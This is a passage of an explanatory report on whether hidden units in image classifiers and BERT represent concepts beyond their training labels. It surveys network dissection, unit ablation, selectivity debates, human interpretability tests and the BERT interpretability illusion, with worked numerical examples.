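# Whether hidden units in BERT and image classifiers have meaning beyond their training labels

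## What hidden units are, and where the training labels enter

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence, into output numbers that people read as an answer. The calculation passes through a series of layers and uses adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the right answer, or label, for many examples, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. The values that the network computes between input and output are its hidden activations, and each component of these intermediate layers is a hidden unit.

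Training labels apply only to the network's final output. A photograph may be labelled "dog", but no label specifies what any hidden unit should compute. Researchers have nevertheless found hidden units that respond to recognisable things, such as a kind of object or a kind of word. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers all study whether such units mean anything, and whether the meaning would belong to the network or to the person examining it. The answer depends partly on how the networks are built and how far into them the labels' influence extends.

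### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. The classic design is the convolutional network, which is built from filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On an evenly lit patch, the sum is 0. On a patch with a dark left column (pixel value 0) and bright middle and right columns (pixel value 1), the sum is 3. So this filter responds to vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right. The network then usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. An engineer could write this filter by hand, but in practice filters start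 as random numbers and training adjusts them.

A layer has many filters, and each one turns the image into a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer's filters run over those maps, so they can respond to arrangements of patterns, and later layers repeat the process. The last layer converts the final maps into one score per category.

To compare the scores with a label, the network first turns them into probabilities. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the categories cat, dog and car have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct category, so if the photograph shows a dog, the loss is about 1.41. It would fall to 0 if the network put all its probability on "dog". Even at this stage, the word "dog" is stored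 in a list outside the network, and the loss trains the network to raise its second output for photographs that people labelled "dog".

### BERT

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on labels taken from the text itself, so no human had to annotate it. BERT is a transformer, a network that keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates all the vectors layer by layer. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, has 12 layers and 110 million weights. Each layer passes 768 numbers per token to the next, and these numbers are the token's hidden state.

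Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, each token's hidden state takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens on both sides. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. From the hidden state x, it computes 3,072 numbers n = GELU(w·x + b), where GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and each n has its own weights w and offset b. Each n scales its own fixed vector of 768 numbers, and the layer adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the hidden state.

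*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for values that come straight out of a nonlinearity such as GELU, and calls the coordinates of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". The distinction is worth keeping because a finding about one kind need not hold for the other. Across its 12 layers, BERT-base has 9,216 hidden-state coordinates and 36,864 feed-forward neurons per token.

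BERT's main training task is to fill in missing words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and trains the network to predict the original tokens at those positions. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the chosen word. The program replaces "hairy" with a special mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving, for example, "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The label is "hairy" in every case. The network uses the final hidden state at that position to compute a score for every item in the vocabulary. As with the dog photograph, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy compares them with the label. Devlin and colleagues argue that the network has to keep a context-dependent representation of every token, because nothing in the input marks which of the ordinary-looking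 words it will have to predict.

In the second task, the model predicts whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. Half the time it did, and half the time it comes from somewhere else in the corpus. Every input starts with a special classification token, CLS, whose final hidden state feeds a two-way output, "next" or "not next". The trained model is right 97% to 98% of the time. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the two tasks.

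BERT's CLS token has an assigned role, but its content depends on training. Of all BERT's tokens, CLS looks most like one with an assigned meaning, because its final state serves as a summary of the whole input when BERT is fine-tuned for classification. Before fine-tuning, the CLS vector carries whatever helped with the next-sentence task, and a footnote in the BERT paper warns that it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence.

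### How the loss reaches a hidden unit

A network small enough to check by hand shows what hidden units get from training. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = 2·h1 − h2

With the input (1, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and y is 5. Suppose the label for this input is 4 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 4)². The training algorithm works backwards from the output, calculating how fast the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. These rates are called gradients. The gradient for y is 1. Raising h1 slightly raises y by twice as much, so the gradient for h1 is 2. The gradient for h2 is −1. The algorithm then uses these to calculate gradients for the weights that feed each unit. For h1, the weight gradients are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4, so training lowers both weights, the second by twice as much as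 the first.

The label 4 therefore affects h1 only through a weight update that makes h1 slightly smaller on this input. The calculation contains no target value for h1 and no description of what it should detect. The same is true for every filter in a classifier, every hidden-state coordinate in BERT, and the hidden units of later GPT-type transformers, which learn to predict the next token instead of a masked one. What a hidden unit ends up responding to results from millions of such updates to initially random weights.

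### Swapping and rescaling

If the two hidden units are listed in the opposite order and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the output is −1·1 + 2·3, which is still 5. The output is also unchanged for every other input. If the random starting weights had been swapped in the same way, training on the same examples would have produced the same network with its two units exchanged, so the labels don't determine which unit comes first.

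In BERT, the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer can be reordered independently of the other layers without changing the model's output. The 768 hidden-state coordinates are more constrained, because each layer adds its results to the vector it received. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, show that any reordering of these coordinates must be the same from input to output. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, applied such a reordering to BERT-base and found that the output scores changed by about 0.00002, which is rounding error. Sweeney concludes that "which neuron is this?" has no answer until someone fixes a coordinate system.

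We can also rescale a hidden unit without changing the output. If we multiply h1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, h1 becomes 30, its outgoing weight becomes 0.2, and y is still 6 − 1 = 5. This works for every input because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z).

BERT's feed-forward neurons cannot trade scale exactly between their incoming and outgoing weights, because GELU's output does not scale in proportion to its input. GELU(0.1) is about 0.054, whereas a tenth of GELU(1) is about 0.084. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) examines the parts of a transformer and finds that attention still allows exact trades of scale between pairs of weight matrices, while a GELU feed-forward block does not.

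Rescaling h1 by a factor of 10 leaves the little network's loss unchanged but affects the rest of training. The weights into h1 become ten times larger and their gradients ten times smaller, so a plain gradient step changes those weights a hundred times less relative to their size. Kim tested this kind of change on a transformer of 124 million weights by rescaling matched pairs of matrices partway through training. The immediate change in loss was tiny, but by the end of training the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse than that of an unedited copy. BERT's training also included weight decay, which favours small weights. The squares of the three weights attached to h1 sum to 6 before the rescaling and 200.04 after it, so weight decay would work against the rescaled version. Training therefore doesn't assign names to hidden units, and although the labels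 don't determine a unit's scale, optimisation can favour one scale over another.

Hidden units still differ in what they do after they are reordered or rescaled. h1 still responds to the sum of the two inputs, and h2 still responds to the excess of the second over the first. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They catalogue the known ways of changing such a network's weights without changing its function, and show that certain features survive all of them. Every version of the small network that these changes can produce contains at least one unit that switches on or off along the line x1 + x2 = 0, because the output has a crease there.

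Separately trained BERTs give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Verma and Elbayad used five BERTs trained from different random starting weights and with the training text in different orders. Mixing the weights of two models position by position does badly, because unit 17 in one has no particular connection with unit 17 in the other. When Verma and Elbayad first paired units whose activations rose and fell together, and reordered one model to match, the mixtures consistently had lower loss. Some of what the units respond to therefore recurs across training runs, but at different positions.

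In their catalogue, Theiss and colleagues also warn that a network can have extra hidden units that don't affect its output. If we add h3 = ReLU(x1) to the example with an outgoing weight of 0, the output is still 5, even though h3 equals x1 whenever x1 is positive. With enough such units, hidden activations can be almost unrelated in two networks that compute exactly the same function, or nearly alike in two that compute different functions. Finding that a unit responds to something therefore doesn't show that the network uses that response.

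### Three questions in "intrinsic meaning"

People who ask whether hidden units have intrinsic meaning are usually asking several questions at once. One is whether a unit tracks, or varies with, something absent from the label set. This is the easiest to test, by comparing activations with an independent record of what was in the input. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) mention a convolutional network trained only to name categories of object. A simple linear readout can recover an object's pose, which was never a label, from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output layer.

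Another question is whether the network relies on the unit to carry that information. It doesn't rely on the idle unit h3, even though h3 tracks x1. Pose in the middle layers is a harder case, because the network might need it to recognise a chair from behind, or might just not have discarded it yet. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the activation and observe the output. Even if the output changes, the network may not be using the unit for the information it appears to carry. Removing a unit that responds to wheels, for example, may damage the recognition of cars because later layers were using it to detect roundness.

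The remaining question is whether a unit's content is independent of the person interpreting it. Baker and colleagues point to cells in the visual cortex that fire at a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a bit of surface texture, so correlation alone does not determine which of these the cell represents. The same problem arises in the small network. If x1 and x2 are a shop's takings on Saturday and Sunday, h1 is the weekend's total and h2 is how much Sunday's takings exceeded Saturday's. If the inputs are two temperature readings instead, h2 is a rise in temperature, although the weights are the same. Something beyond the arithmetic must determine what a unit represents, and theories of content differ over whether that is the unit's causes, its function or its place in the whole system.

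A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Baker and colleagues distinguish carrying information from being useful, being in a usable format and actually being used. They deliberately offer no single definition of "representation", and acknowledge that even they may not all agree on one.

This report uses two terms to avoid prejudging whether hidden units have meaning. A *grounded state* is an internal state that a test has tied to something specifiable outside the network, such as an object, a word or a grammatical relation. The specification can't depend on the unit itself, because every hidden unit responds to "the inputs that activate this unit", and every unit would then count as grounded. A unit that reliably fires at lamps is grounded in this sense whether or not it refers to lamps in the way that the word "lamp" does. An *anonymous state* affects the output,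 but nobody has tied it to any such thing outside the network.

Both terms are matters of degree. A unit may fire for most lamps and also for the occasional full moon, or lamps may explain its strongest activations but not its weaker ones. Intervening on a state gives stronger evidence of what it represents than correlation does. Whether a state is "anonymous" depends on how thoroughly people have searched as much as on the network. A state may stop being anonymous when someone compares it with the right concept, or it may stay anonymous because no human concept fits.

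## Units in image classifiers that match objects nobody labelled

A single layer of an image classifier can have hundreds of hidden units, and each might match any of thousands of concepts. Network dissection checks every combination automatically. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared units with photographs that people had labelled pixel by pixel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a computer vision model to do the labelling instead. The steps below follow the 2020 version.

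### How network dissection works

In the deepest layers, a unit's activation map is coarse, perhaps 14 by 14 values for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the method first stretches the map to the size of the photograph. It then sets a threshold for each unit that the unit's activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions across the test photographs. The unit counts as "on" wherever its activation is above that threshold.

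Because each unit has its own threshold, rescaling a unit doesn't change where it is on.

Next, a segmentation model, which is a separate network that assigns concepts to individual pixels, goes through the same photographs. It marks the positions of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. The method compares each unit with each concept by intersection over union, or IoU:

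IoU = (positions where the unit is on and the concept is present) / (positions where the unit is on, the concept is present, or both)

Suppose the unit is on at 100 positions, lamps cover 150, and 30 positions are in both groups. The IoU is 30 / (100 + 150 − 30), or about 14%. Bau and colleagues name each unit after its highest-scoring concept and disregard any match below 4%.

The 4% cut-off is stricter than it sounds. If the 100 positions in the example fell at random, only about 1.5 would land on lamps, giving an IoU of 0.6%. Taking the best match out of 1,825 concepts makes a chance match more likely, but chance can't explain most of the matches, because Zhou and colleagues found that random combinations of the same units matched 80% fewer concepts.

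The 1% threshold also limits how high a score can go. A unit that is on at 1% of positions can't score more than 2% against a concept that covers half of them, however well it tracks that concept. A concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions can never pass the cut-off. For a rare object that covers only 0.2% of positions, the maximum is 20%, because the unit must also be on where the object is absent. The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. The score is therefore better for comparing units than for judging how well any one of them matches a concept.

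A unit that matches a recognisable concept will get a poor score if that concept is missing from the method's list, as Zhou and colleagues pointed out in 2017. They also asked people to judge the method's labels for AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. For interpretable units in its last convolutional layer, 71% of the votes on the method's labels were favourable, compared with 91% for human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements were about which description to use. For example, people called one unit a detector of windows, while the method labelled it "chequered".

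### Airplanes without an airplane label

Bau and colleagues analysed VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. It was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs each labelled with one of 365 kinds of scene, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". The labels don't mark the objects in the scene.

The last convolutional layer has 512 units. Together, they matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and more than one unit matched some of these concepts. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, so units match more classes of whole objects towards the output.

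Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. Five of the scene labels relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs of these scenes don't always show an airplane. To check the match, Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories, including "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's peak activation was above 23.4, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs correctly classified and the share of other photographs correctly classified, so guessing would score 50%.

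Unit 150 therefore tracks something absent from the label set, and does so in photographs from a different collection, so it is a grounded state as defined earlier. The test can't completely separate airplanes from things that often appear with them, such as open sky, but the unit's on region overlaps the airplanes themselves far more than it would by chance.

### Why scene labels favour object units

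Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already found units that respond to particular objects in a network trained to classify 205 kinds of scene. To find which parts of a photograph the network needed, they repeatedly deleted the region that mattered least to the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, but a window remained in only 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstore photographs.

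A small calculation shows how scene labels could produce a unit for beds. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each category's score is that category's predicted probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. In a network with three categories, bedroom, hotel room and street, a hidden unit might happen to raise the first two scores and lower the third, with outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −1.

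Suppose the network assigns a bedroom photograph probabilities of 0.4 for bedroom, 0.3 for hotel room and 0.3 for street. The gradients for the three scores are −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The unit's weights to those scores are 1, 1 and −1, so its gradient is −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6. The loss would fall if the unit were more active, so training strengthens its response to whatever is in the photograph. A hotel room photograph with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has the same effect. For a street photograph with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2, so training weakens the response. Over many photographs, the unit comes to respond to things that bedrooms and hotel rooms share and streets lack. Beds fit that description well, but so do pillows and bedside lamps, and the calculation does not favour beds over the others.

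If this explanation is right, units should match the objects that best distinguish one scene from another, which needn't be the most common objects. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2014 with photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units matching an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Of the 256 units in the layer they studied, 115 didn't match any object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these units might represent textures or parts, or that the network hadn't finished learning.

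Retraining a network on different labels also changes what some of its units match. Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on ImageNet, which has many dog categories, and trained it further on scenes. Two units that had matched dogs came to match horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Another that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls. Of the 256 units in the layer they examined, 139 kept their original concept. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts often looked alike in colour or texture, which suggests that training adapts existing responses where possible.

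Zhou and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks derived from the images themselves. These networks had many texture units but relatively few object units. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

Object units can also form in image generators trained without human categories as labels. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The training photographs were all of kitchens and had no individual labels. The researchers compared the generator's units with the objects in the images it produced and found 19 units in one middle layer that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects.

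A generator's units activate before the image exists, so the test is whether a unit helps to produce an object, not whether it detects one. In a second generator, trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area of trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Walls and windows appeared in their place. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at chosen positions, doors of a fitting size and style appeared on buildings, but almost never in trees or the sky.

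The generators show that a network can learn to represent trees and doors as separate components without a list of categories, although people still chose which photographs to collect. Removing the 20 units left nearly half the tree pixels, so other units must also help generate trees.

### Removing units from the classifier

Bau and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 relies on its object units by setting chosen units to zero without retraining the network. They then measured how well it could distinguish one kind of scene from all others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

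The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four out of 512 lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, barely better than guessing, while accuracy across all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept only those 20 units, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy, but its accuracy across all classes fell to 2.1%.

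The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so the effect isn't a result of choosing units that happened to matter for the test photographs.

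These results show that recognition of each scene relies on a small group of units. They are weaker evidence that the network uses the snow unit to represent snow. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy, whatever concept they matched. Later layers might be using the snow unit to detect whiteness, as in the earlier example of wheels and roundness. The snow reading is plausible because the four most important units all match things you would expect at a ski resort. The units that mattered to many different scenes also matched concepts most closely, as we'd expect if an object unit gets its gradients from every scene in which the object is useful.

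An experiment with adversarial images gives some further evidence that these units matter to the classification. Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of a ski resort photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom, although it looked the same to a person. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where there were none. The classifier seems to use these units to reach its answer, but a unit can evidently be active when its object is absent.

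### The dispute over selective units

Two years before the ski-resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had argued that units with a clear preference are no more important than other units. They measured a unit's preference for one output category with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

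Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the others. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit active for only one category has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss changed. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with this change. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers also found no evidence that selective units mattered more in a large network trained on ImageNet. They concluded that trying to understand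 networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall performance is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

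This damage barely shows in overall accuracy, because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the worst-affected category for each unit, selectivity did predict the size of the drop. Some drop in the worst of 365 categories is likely by chance, so they repeated the test on random combinations of units and found that single units had more specialised effects than the combinations did.

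They also tested whether the concept a unit matches predicts which category will be worst affected. They trained a simple classifier on the concept scores of units from three networks and applied it to the units of two others. It correctly predicted the worst-affected category for 38.67% of units. With 365 possible categories, this is good evidence that the matches carry information about what the units do.

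The two groups agree that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy. But averaging across categories explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because a 23-point drop in one of ten categories would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points. The training method may be part of the explanation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, and found that it made units less selective. Zhou and colleagues also found in 2018 that it reduced the information about particular classes in individual units.

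Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that they measured selectivity for output categories, not features. A unit that responds to beds in a scene classifier would be active in bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, which would lower its selectivity for any one scene. Their finding therefore doesn't directly apply to such units.

### How good the detectors are

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that none of these units is selective enough to be called an object detector. They recorded AlexNet's activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly and applied several measures of selectivity to about 5,200 hidden units.

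One measure came from Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study, which had looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and counted a unit as a detector if at least three-quarters of them shared a theme. By this standard, AlexNet has a detector for Monarch butterflies, since Monarchs made up 98% of the unit's top 60. But there were 1,241 Monarchs in the whole collection, and the other measures give a very different impression of the same unit:

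| Measure for the Monarch unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among its 60 strongest images | 98% |
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Informedness at its best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarchs that are in the top 60 | 5% |
| Monarchs with an activation of exactly 0 | 5.8% |
| Images above its best threshold that are not Monarchs | over 99% |

Informedness is the share of Monarchs above a threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The highest informedness of any hidden unit was 0.91, for another Monarch unit. Gale and colleagues report that for this unit too, over 99% of the images above its best threshold were false alarms, meaning images of something else, and that no unit had a false alarm share below 96%. The 99% looks slightly too high, because with so few Monarchs in the collection, an informedness of 0.91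 allows at most about 98%.

The selectivity index did badly in this comparison. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the images that activated it most was orangutans. Because the index compares averages, a unit that is active for one photograph and inactive for every other gets a perfect score. This casts some doubt on the index, which Morcos and colleagues used, although they got similar results with mutual information, a measure of how much a unit's activation reveals about the category.

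Gale and colleagues also examined units that network dissection had matched to buses. The best of these in the scene-trained VGG-16 had 53 bus images among the 100 that activated it most strongly. That falls short of the three-quarters standard, but only 300 of the 100,000 images in the test were of buses, so a random 100 would usually include none.

#### What people see in a unit's preferred images

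In activation maximisation, researchers create images that a unit responds to strongly. They keep the network's weights fixed and change the image in small steps, using the gradient to increase the unit's activation. Changing the pixels without constraints usually produces noise that people can't interpret, so Gale and colleagues adjusted the input to an image generator instead, which kept the results fairly realistic.

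Researchers made 100 images for each unit and showed them together to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and 3.1% of those in the next layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units, which training had assigned to object categories.

When people saw an object in a conv5 unit's images, they mostly agreed on what it was. But their answer matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly only 34.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% for output units. Interpretable images are therefore not good evidence that a hidden unit selectively detects what people see in them.

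The low figure for conv5 isn't strong evidence that its units have no meaning, either. About 40% of the output units failed the same test, even though each has an assigned category, so the test misses many units that correspond to objects. Viewers were also told to answer no for textures, colours and shapes, so units that matched these counted as failures. Zhou and colleagues accepted such themes in 2014, and about 60% of the units in each layer met their standard.

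#### Rare objects and false alarms

Much of the apparent difference between the units behind Bau and colleagues' 85.6% and Gale and colleagues' 99% comes from how rare the objects are. Unit 150's balanced accuracy of 85.6% is the average of the share of airplanes it detects and the share of other images it correctly rejects. We assume both shares are 85.6%, but this is a guess because only the average was published. If ImageNet's 1,000 categories are equally common, its two airplane categories make up 0.2% of the photographs.

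Out of 100,000 photographs, 200 show airplanes, and the unit fires for about 171 of them. The other 99,800 don't, and the unit fires for 14.4% of those, or about 14,371. The chance that a photograph shows an airplane when the unit fires is therefore

171 / (171 + 14,371) ≈ 1.2%

So almost 99% of the unit's firings are false alarms, even though it has exactly the accuracy that Bau and colleagues reported. The object is so rare that even a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than there are objects.

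We can convert Gale and colleagues' informedness scores to balanced accuracy by adding 1 and halving the result. The Monarch unit with an informedness of 0.91 has a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, and the one in the table has 91%. Gale and colleagues offered these units as evidence against object detectors, but by this measure both are more accurate than unit 150, the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues offered as evidence for them. However, "Monarch" was one of AlexNet's training labels, so unit 150 is more relevant to whether units have meaning beyond the labels.

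A unit with so many false alarms can still be useful because later layers combine it with many others. When the unit fires, the probability of an airplane rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, which is too low to identify an airplane from this unit alone. If four units were this accurate and made their errors independently, the probability of an airplane would be about 71% when all four fired. Real units' errors overlap, so the true gain would be smaller. This calculation also counts each unit only as firing or not firing, while later layers receive the strength of each activation.

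Rarity doesn't explain everything Gale and colleagues found. The unit in the table had an activation of 0 for 72 Monarchs, and it would still not have responded to them if Monarchs were common. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. They also accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The evidence suggests that some hidden units carry substantial information about objects, including objects absent from the training labels, but none of those tested comes close to identifying an object on its own.

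### Larger and newer models

The 2017 dissection results give mixed evidence on whether better models have clearer units than AlexNet and VGG-16, which are old and small by current standards. Deeper networks matched more distinct concepts in their last convolutional layer, but those layers differ in their number of units, and VGG-16 matched the most concepts per unit.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understood units in image models. They showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Across nine models, differences in model size, training set size, architecture and training method did not make the units easier to understand.

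Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have been right half the time. Instead, participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two of the nine models, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 came out ahead once the researchers compared each score with that model's baseline.

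They therefore designed two tests that don't involve choosing between images. In one, participants studied examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. In the other, participants described the feature in their own words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, so the results don't apply to single units. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, much as BERT processes tokens.

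The larger of two models trained on human category labels scored 86 on the clicking test, where chance is 50. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with text, scored 79.7 and 71.4. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 71 and 79.6. The descriptions gave a similar ranking. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed features that work well for the task but are hard for people to understand.

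Alternatively, human labels may push a network towards human concepts, which would fit the shortage of object units in the label-free classifiers of 2017. The choice of features may also have helped the label-trained models, because Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories.

Features were not significantly easier to understand in models that were better at classifying images or outlining objects. But the study covered only six models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand than diffuse ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and the clicking score. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking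 test and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

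## What single units in BERT respond to

Network dissection requires photographs labeled with where each concept appears. Researchers rarely have such labels for text, so they usually collect the sentences that activate a hidden unit most strongly and look for something those sentences have in common. As the Monarch unit in AlexNet showed, a unit's strongest examples can make it look more selective than it is. In BERT, a unit's strongest examples can also suggest a different meaning depending on which collection of text they come from.

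### The interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base. Of these, 164,246 were Quora questions, 198,085 came from online novels, 203,736 came from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 58,645 came from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia. For each sentence, they kept the final hidden state of the CLS token. They call its 768 coordinates "neurons", though these are not feed-forward neurons.

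Unit 221 of the same BERT network had its highest values on different kinds of sentences in three datasets. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they opened with a date and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would probably have called it a song-title unit.

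To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen unit, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates with random weights), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

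| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random sentences seldom shared a pattern, so the sentences that activate a unit most strongly do tend to have something in common. But the top sentences for random directions shared patterns just as often. The patterns also changed from corpus to corpus, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

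These samples are small. The published results for units add up to 25 across the four corpora, with five to eight in each, so the annotators seem to have judged 25 sets of sentences in total rather than 25 units in every corpus. A result of 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 91%. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish top sentences from random ones, but it could easily have failed to show a modest advantage of units over random directions.

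### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its CLS state with high accuracy.

For example, suppose a state had two coordinates instead of 768, with Quora questions clustered around (0, 5) and Wikipedia sentences around (0, −5). The questions with the highest first coordinate might be at (2, 5) and (2.1, 4.8), and the Wikipedia sentences with the highest first coordinate at (2, −5) and (2.1, −4.9). All four have almost the same first coordinate, but the questions are far from the Wikipedia sentences and could easily be about something else.

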